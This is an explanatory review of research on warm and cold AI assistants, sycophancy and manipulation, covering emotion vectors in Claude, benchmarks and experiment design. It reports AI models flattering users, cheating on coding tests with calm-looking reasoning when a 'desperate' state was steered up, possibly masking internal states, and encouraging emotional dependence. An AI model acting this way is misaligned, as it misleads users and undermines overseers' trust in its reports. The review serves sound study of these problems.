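The developer also needs a way to decide which reply is warmer. *HumT DumT* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky, introduced automatic scores for human-like language, including its warmth, and a method for making models sound less human-like. The warmth score uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". The *Nature* study used this score to track its models during training, and human raters confirmed that the warm models seemed warmer.

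Shi and colleagues found that the score is a poor guide to empathy. When people rated pairs of replies to the same question, the score matched their judgment of which was more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it 80% of the time. Warmth and empathy differ, so the score may still measure what its designers intended. But a developer who trained a model to lower it could end up with replies that GPT-2 scores as distant and users still find caring.

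Even if the assistant scores well, its training data could pass on other habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that wrote its preference data, even when the data seem neutral. The researchers had not thoroughly removed references to sycophancy from the data, so remaining references may partly explain the transfer. Still, a developer who asks a sycophantic model to write flat replies for training may be teaching the new assistant to be sycophantic in a flat tone.

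Editing finished replies requires no training. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng and colleagues collected nine kinds of edit from earlier research. Some delete human-like language, such as "I", verbs like "think" and "understand", or claims about having a body. Others replace it with mechanical terms like "process" and "retrieve", or add a statement such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

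An editor can check each of these changes, which is harder with a retrained model. But the edit comes after the model has produced its recommendation, so it can't remove a bias in it. The added statements could make matters worse, because a chatbot that denies having opinions may seem more objective when it agrees with the user.

An editor would also struggle to know when to stop editing, since at least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the replies in the study. Even long answers and the line "Confidence: 100%" seemed human to some readers.

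### Emotion inside the model

All four methods aim at what the assistant writes. A model may also have internal states that work somewhat like emotions, and removing the words might leave these in place. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded its activations as it processed them. For each emotion they calculated:

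**emotion vector = average activations for stories about that emotion − average activations across all the emotions**

After removing patterns that also appear in neutral text, the researchers could measure how active each vector was in any conversation. They could also use each as a steering vector, like the one in the month-long trial of warm and cold models.

The "loving" vector was strongly active in the most sycophantic parts of Claude's replies, such as the opening of an overly supportive reply to someone who believed a dead grandfather was communicating through flickering lights. Strengthening the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

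In one example, a user claims to paint future disasters before they happen. Claude normally disagrees politely and suggests ways to test the claim. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it wrote, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." With that vector weakened, it rejected the claim more bluntly than usual. With the "calm" vector weakened, it swore at the user and told them they were having a mental breakdown, so weakening a positive emotion did not make the reply emotionless.

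These results seem to conflict with the cold fine-tuning experiment, in which coldness did little to reduce errors. One explanation is that steering changes an internal state that contributes to both warmth and agreement, while fine-tuning on cold rewrites may mostly change the wording. The studies also used different models and tests. Nobody appears to have measured the "loving" vector in a model before and after cold fine-tuning, which would show whether the training removes the state or only its expression.

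An internal state can affect what a model does without showing in its wording. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, for example with code that worked for the test cases but not in general. When they went from weakening the "desperate" vector to strengthening it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In some cases the text showed no sign of desperation, and the reasoning read as calm and methodical.

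Anthropic's summary of its research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), warns that training models to suppress emotional expression may not remove the underlying states and could instead teach models to mask them, "a form of learned deception that could generalize in undesirable ways". The warning is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They changed the internal states directly rather than training a model to hide them.

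The closest test suggests the opposite. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied Google's Gemma models, which often express despair when users keep rejecting their answers. One reply began "I give up. Seriously" and went on to capital letters and crying emojis. Preference training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over to other kinds of question, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

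Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion inside the model and concluded that the training had suppressed the internal states along with the words. Fine-tuning on calm replies alone failed, perhaps because the model needed the frustrated replies as examples of what to avoid. Cold rewriting also relies on imitation, so it could also fail to change the internal state.

This evidence concerns a model's own distress, not its warmth toward users, and it comes from one fairly small model. The researchers warn that in more capable models, removing the expression without removing its cause might not be enough. Still, the evidence shows that training away an emotional style can do more than hide it.

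It is also unclear how closely these states resemble human emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, points out that each emotion has a consistent signature in Claude, while human emotions vary a good deal in how they appear in the brain. He also argues that sorting situations and shaping outputs is only a small part of what emotions do. For manipulation, the resemblance matters less than the effect on behavior. If an internal state makes an assistant more likely to endorse a bad decision, hiding its outward signs would not improve the advice, and the user would have one less reason to question it.

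### Training warm disagreement

A developer could instead keep the warmth and train the assistant to disagree when it should. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Sofroniew and colleagues propose aiming for the manner of a trusted advisor rather than a flatterer or a harsh critic.

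The comparison of newer models suggests that this is feasible, because one of them had a relatively low rate of sycophancy while rarely ignoring people's feelings. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 26.2%, but it also failed to respond properly to what users shared in 26.4% of the conversations that tested for this. GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy was almost as low (27.4%), and it failed to respond properly in only 0.9% of those conversations.

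Attempts to train this combination have had mixed results. In their second set of training examples, Shi and colleagues matched tone to task: direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine and safety, warm for emotional support, and firm for questions that invite sycophancy. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, the largest gain from any of their fine-tuning methods. The model still gave the sycophantic answer about nine times in ten, and it got worse at writing code.

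Claude's post-training is another example. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model and found that post-training had increased the activity of gloomy and reflective states and reduced that of enthusiastic ones. The finished model was also blunter. When a user called it basically perfect, the base model gave a flattered but modest reply, while the finished model replied that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". That reply turns down flattery by claiming a feeling, which Suleyman's proposal would prohibit. A rule against all emotional expression would therefore remove it along with sycophantic replies.

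Teaching an assistant to disagree warmly is meant to reduce unwarranted agreement. It wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants colder assistants, because people could still become attached to an assistant that disagrees with them kindly. No one has yet shown that honest disagreement would offset the attachment that warmth creates.

### What developers say about tone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described warmth as a goal. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, in which the company aims for "empathetic" and "engaging" models. They also cite a 2024 statement by Anthropic about building models that keep a "warm relationship" with users.

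The best-known failure of this approach came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread reports of excessive flattery. The company said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback, which can reward flattery. The update had changed the model's personality, but the main complaint was that it endorsed bad ideas, and fewer compliments alone would not have fixed that.

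Anthropic has more recently gone further in defending emotional expression. In its summary of the research on emotion concepts, it says that if internal states influence a model, people are better off with systems that express those states visibly than with systems that learn to conceal them. It also suggests training models on texts that show "composed empathy" and "warmth while maintaining appropriate boundaries". Anthropic's preference for visible expression conflicts with proposals to ban emotional language, because it treats that language as information about the model. This information is useful only if the words match the internal state, and the programming experiment showed that they sometimes don't.

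OpenAI lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT in its settings, so people who dislike warmth can avoid it. But the people most attached to a warm assistant are probably the least likely to switch. Someone who picks a more matter-of-fact personality may also expect more honest answers, but results from models that researchers trained to be cold suggest they might mostly get the same answers with less sympathy.

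## How to measure whether a change of tone lowers manipulation

To learn whether a colder tone lowers manipulation, researchers have to vary what the assistant says as well as how it sounds, and compare what people end up believing with the truth. Persuasion alone is easy to measure, but a fall in persuasion could simply mean that users have started to ignore good advice.

### Crossing tone with content

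Suppose researchers collect 40 claims that are known to be true or false but that many people are unsure about, such as the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold. Each participant rates how likely one claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, discusses it with an assistant, and rates it again. The assistant uses a warm or a flat tone and argues for either the right answer or the wrong one. With this factorial design, which has one group for each of the four combinations, researchers can test whether a flat tone weakens misleading arguments more than accurate ones.

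Of the experiments on tone, the one by Cheng and colleagues came closest to this, because it gave people agreeing and disagreeing replies in both styles. *Personalized to Persuade* also had four groups, but its assistant argued against the experts in all of them, and its scenario had no correct answer.

The misleading replies should include selective truths as well as false claims. To study sycophancy, researchers would vary whether the assistant agrees with the user. They would need some users who are right and some who are wrong, because if every user were wrong, an assistant that always disagreed would look like an improvement.

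The warm and flat replies must also make the same claims. This is hard in a live chat, because people may respond differently to a warm assistant and so prompt it to make different arguments. One solution is to have a model with no instructions about tone choose the claims and write a plain draft of each reply, then have a second model rewrite the draft as warm or flat. Researchers can then compare the two versions for claims, hedges, length and readability before anyone takes part. This check would have caught the difference in readability in the flood-barrier experiment.

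The test also needs a control group that has no conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave about a third of their 10,101 participants cards to turn over instead of a chatbot. The cards favored one side, as the chatbot did, so the comparison showed how much a conversation added to reading. In the experiments on health supplements, the cards presented arguments as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. A chatbot with no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did, but it may still have influenced them. A test of tone should therefore also include a group that sees no arguments. That group would also show how much people's answers change simply because they are asked twice.

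### Building a neutral assistant

Researchers often compare a warm or agreeable assistant with a neutral one, but people react to neutrality too. In the pilot work for the imagined disputes, people often took a reply as approval when it was neutral about who was right. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 5.2 for the agreeing chatbot, 4.6 for the opposing one and 5.5 for the balanced one. Agreement seems to increase trust when compared with opposition, but not when compared with a balanced view.

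In their three-week study of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a challenging version of the assistant because they expected challenge to have its own effects. Their neutral version presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. That is a reasonable definition of neutral, but it gave users points of view that an affirming assistant might leave out. The difference between the neutral and affirming versions could therefore come from the extra perspectives as well as the lack of agreement.

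An assistant's default behavior isn't neutral either. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two possible answers, after the user had stated a view. With no special instructions, the model gave the answer that matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the question set. The figure would be about 50% if the user's view had no influence. Default models also tend to sound warm, and even the neutral chatbot in the flood-barrier experiment seemed mildly warm. A developer who compares a default assistant with a warmer one may learn little about a flat one, so the experiment should include all three.

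Before the main experiment, people who aren't taking part in it should rate how warm each reply sounds and, separately, whether it seems to take the user's side. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) classifies replies by their stance toward the user's perspective, and its scheme could help with the second rating. Some overlap between the ratings is probably unavoidable. "I think this loan is a mistake" may seem like a harsher verdict without a sympathetic opening, even though the advice is the same. Researchers can measure that effect, but removing it would also remove part of what warmth does.

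### Outcomes that can differ

Studies of manipulation measure at least six outcomes, and a change of tone could affect some of them without affecting the others.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the assistant | Questions about trust, warmth and objectivity | Whether the assistant influenced anyone |
| Belief change | Ratings of a claim before and after | Whether the new belief is more accurate |
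| Decision | A choice involving real money or effort | The reasons for the choice |
| Accuracy of the final belief | Distance from the correct answer | Whether the person was given good reasons |
| Noticing | A question about whether the assistant had an aim | Whether noticing helped the person resist |
| Persistence | The same questions several weeks later | Decisions the person made in the meantime |

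People's ratings of an AI are the easiest measure to collect and probably the most misleading. For example, warnings about sycophancy lowered people's opinion of an AI without clearly reducing its influence on them.

An AI's effect on beliefs can also differ from its effect on decisions. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to sign a petition or speak to an adviser, and let them give up part of a cash bonus for a charity, an investment or a trial of a supplement. In the experiments on health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to make these commitments than those in the United States and the United Kingdom, although their existing beliefs were less likely to grow stronger. An experiment that measured only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently. Most comparisons between India and the other two countries showed significant differences, so the results of a test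 of tone in one country may not apply in another.

To measure whether people notice manipulation, researchers also need to know how often people suspect an honest assistant. Suppose that 30% of people suspect a manipulative warm assistant and 25% suspect an honest warm one, compared with 15% and 2% for flat assistants. More people suspect the manipulative assistant when it is warm, but mostly because warmth makes them suspicious of honest assistants too. They tell the two apart better when the tone is flat, where the gap is 13 percentage points instead of 5. Researchers should ask about suspicion after measuring the main outcomes, because asking could make people suspicious.

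Persistence is the outcome researchers measure least often. Shen and colleagues, for example, recorded beliefs only right after people talked with an assistant that had a hidden incentive. Effects can fade a lot, as they did in the experiment with elite debaters. But a researcher can't ethically leave people with a false belief about antibiotics for a month to see whether it lasts. Akbulut and colleagues used made-up investment funds, supplements and charities to avoid real harm. Invented claims like these would allow a longer follow-up, although people may forget them faster than claims that matter to them.

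### A score for discernment

The four groups in the factorial design make it possible to calculate how well people's changes of mind track the truth:

**discernment = persuasion toward true claims − persuasion toward false claims**

In each case, persuasion is the average change in belief toward the assistant's position, minus any change in the control group. The numbers in the table are invented and are in points out of 100. The last column shows the benefit of true claims minus the harm done by false ones, assuming that 90% of what the assistant argues for is true.

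| Assistant | Toward true claims | Toward false claims | Discernment | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 |
| Flat, less persuasive overall | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.0 |
| Flat, less persuasive when wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8 |

In the second row, the flat tone reduces persuasion by two points for both kinds of claim. A developer who tested only misleading claims would report that the assistant's harmful influence had fallen by a third. But discernment is still 2, so people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Their beliefs are also less accurate than before, because the assistant is usually right and they now listen to it less. An equal reduction for both kinds of claim would improve accuracy only if more than half of the assistant's claims were false.

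In the third row, the change of tone weakens bad arguments and leaves good ones intact, which is presumably what critics of warm assistants hope for. None of the experiments on tone has shown this pattern, but changing the content can produce it. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, if we treat the theories as false, discernment was 12.9 − 11.9 = 1.0 for the standard model and 11.2 − 4.8 = 6.4 when the model was instructed to use only accurate arguments.

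The score rises even when an assistant manipulates someone into accepting a true claim, for example by making them feel guilty, so researchers need to record the assistant's methods as well as the results. The true and false claims should start with similar ratings, because a person who already rates a claim at 95 can hardly rate it any higher. The score weights all mistakes equally, so a developer who cares most about medical advice would have to calculate it separately for medical claims.

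### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To compare the averages of two groups, they need roughly:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.15, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0225, or about 700 people per group, which is how many Ibrahim and colleagues recruited in their study of warning labels.

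A change in discernment takes more people to detect because it compares two differences:

**change in discernment = (flat, true − flat, false) − (warm, true − warm, false)**

Each of the four averages has its own random error, so the result has twice the variance of a comparison between two groups. To detect a change of 0.15, researchers would need twice as many people in each group, or about 1,400. The four groups would total 5,600 people, or 7,000 with a control group of the same size. If only 70% of participants came back for a follow-up, each group would need to start with 2,000.

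Most of the experiments on tone were much smaller. With 100 people per group, as in the flood-barrier experiment, researchers can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. To detect a difference between two of these differences, such as a change in discernment, they need an effect of at least about 0.56. Belief changes in the conversations that Shen and colleagues recorded had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so these thresholds are about 9 and 12 points. Detecting the two-point falls in the table above would take about 1,900 people per group.

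Researchers can save some of this effort by having each person discuss several claims, some true and some false. They should probably show each person only one tone, because people who see both can compare them and may guess the experiment's purpose.

### Automated tests of the assistant's replies

A large company can afford an experiment with 7,000 people. Paying each person for 15 minutes at $12 an hour, the rate in the study of warning labels, would cost $21,000. But developers change their models too often to run such an experiment for every version. Automated tests are cheaper, because one model plays the user and another scores the replies.

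*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, the automated test most relevant to tone. It measures 14 human-like behaviors, including empathy, validation and claims to have feelings. A simulated user talks to the assistant for five turns in each of 960 conversations about topics such as friendship and career plans. Three models judge each reply, and a behavior counts if at least two of them detect it. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them.

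To check AnthroBench, researchers had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of these behaviors. People rated the version with many behaviors 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. AnthroBench can therefore show whether a developer has made an assistant seem less human, but the study did not measure whether the assistant influenced people less. The list of behaviors also mixes tone with content, because validation can mean either acknowledging a feeling or endorsing an opinion.

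*DarkBench* (2025) covers manipulation more broadly. Its 660 prompts test for six "dark patterns": favoring the developer's own products, trying to retain the user, sycophancy, seeming human, producing harmful content, and sneaking (making covert changes). A developer should look at each category separately. Suppose an assistant shows each pattern in 48% of the relevant conversations, and a flat tone eliminates only the human-like behavior. The average across the six categories would fall to 40%, even though the assistant would favor its developer's products as often as before.

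Combining tone with content in one score is also a problem for measures of sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people in three samples read conversations between a chatbot and a user and describe the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement** (three items), such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint;
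- **Obsequiousness** (three items), such as whether it showed excessive flattery;
- **Excitement** (two items), such as whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

This division is useful because excitement mostly describes tone, while uncritical agreement describes content. In one sample, a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic scored 4.46 for agreement, 3.82 for obsequiousness and 3.93 for excitement, for an overall score of 4.09 out of 5. If a developer removed only its enthusiasm and the excitement score fell to 2, the overall score would drop to about 3.6, even though the chatbot would agree with users as much as before.

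People put more trust in chatbots that seemed excited and less in those that seemed obsequious, while agreement was almost unrelated to trust. These are correlations, and the participants were reading someone else's conversation. People who are flattered themselves may react differently.

Rehani and colleagues then used three language models to apply the scale to 838 conversations, including those that people had rated. The models' scores clearly distinguished the sycophantic chatbot from a more critical one. However, people rated the sycophantic chatbot about 0.4 points higher than the critical one for excitement, while the models rated it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. For agreement, the difference between the two chatbots in the models' ratings was much closer to the difference in people's ratings. Perhaps a model that recognizes a chatbot as sycophantic gives it high scores on every item.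 Such a model would be unsuitable for a test of tone, which depends on scoring enthusiasm and agreement separately.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers many more behaviors. It tested ten current models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. On 12 criteria for behavior that encourages emotional dependence, the models avoided the behavior only 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 59.7%. The models avoided inviting the user to continue in only 1.7% of conversations, although this criterion may be broad enough to include ordinary offers of further help.

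One of the conversations shows why checking for emotional words isn't enough. A simulated user complained that their sister didn't listen, and pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her. The model said it lacked human empathy, but described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation." The reply expresses no affection and includes the kind of disclaimer that critics of warm assistants ask for, yet it encourages the user to prefer the assistant to their sister.

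The benchmark's automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases that several experts had rated. However, the experts often disagreed, and they considered the example conversations an adequate test of the behavior in only 20 of 33 assessments. The benchmark scores what models wrote to simulated users, not the impact on humans that its name refers to.

### Simulated users

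Tests with simulated users depend on those users behaving like real ones. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people found chatbots in simulated companionship conversations slightly more natural than those in real ones, but a conversation can seem natural and still be atypical. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists eight features to compare between simulated and real users: their intentions, feedback, emotions, personal details, knowledge, message length, language and errors. An assistant may respond differently to a simulated user who writes long, patient messages without mistakes than to a tired person on a phone.

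Using simulated participants instead of real ones can change the results. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants, and they suggest that this was because the two groups behaved differently.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to individual users, gives some evidence for using simulated users. It compared the same model's attempts to persuade real people and simulated versions of them, and the scores were similar. But an AI judge produced both sets of scores by reading the conversations, so the result doesn't show that the simulated users changed their minds when the real ones did.

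### Whether test scores predict influence

Researchers who have compared automated scores with actual effects on people have usually found that the scores predict influence poorly. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply nine measures from earlier research to their 1,035 conversations. Eight of them, including measures of deception and mental manipulation, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of people's belief changes. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the assistant seemed, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

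Akbulut and colleagues found something similar by changing the assistant's instructions. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet people who talked to the two versions did not differ significantly in beliefs or actions. Each version had roughly 1,100 people in each domain, so a large difference would probably have shown up. In finance and health, the version told to use cues was more effective on one measure of belief each. Counting cues is still worthwhile if manipulation is wrong in itself, but a developer can't assume that removing two thirds of the cues would reduce influence by the same proportion.

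Naveed and Fain made the most direct comparison by testing the same four versions of a model on benchmarks and with people. The first two columns of the table give the benchmark results: how often the model gave the right answer after a simulated user pressed for a wrong one, and how often it accepted a user's assumptions. The last two show how often people who discussed policy questions with the model changed their opinion or became less confident in it.

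| Version | Right under pressure | Accepted assumptions | Opinion changed | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 20.3% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 50.5% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The versions' benchmark scores differed enormously, but people changed their opinions about equally often with each one. Users also rated the strongly sycophantic version about the same as the default for trust, respect and satisfaction, so a company relying on those ratings would not have noticed that this version abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure.

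The similar rates of opinion change don't prove that the versions had the same influence, because the groups were small. The rates also don't show the direction of the changes, and people who used the accuracy-first version moved further toward disagreeing with the policy statements than people who used the default. The policy questions have no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether that shift made people's views more accurate. The benchmark's simulated user also kept pressing for a wrong answer, which real users may rarely do.

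In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbor, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. On average, people who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words, while people who used the mildly sycophantic version added about 7. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, and the estimates rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points from the default version on a five-point scale. For a simple task like this, even a large difference on a sycophancy benchmark may have little practical effect.

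A follow-up to this study could separate the effects of tone and agreement by adding a warm version that puts accuracy first and a flat version that is sycophantic. If the researchers also replaced the policy questions with claims known to be true or false, they could calculate discernment for each version.
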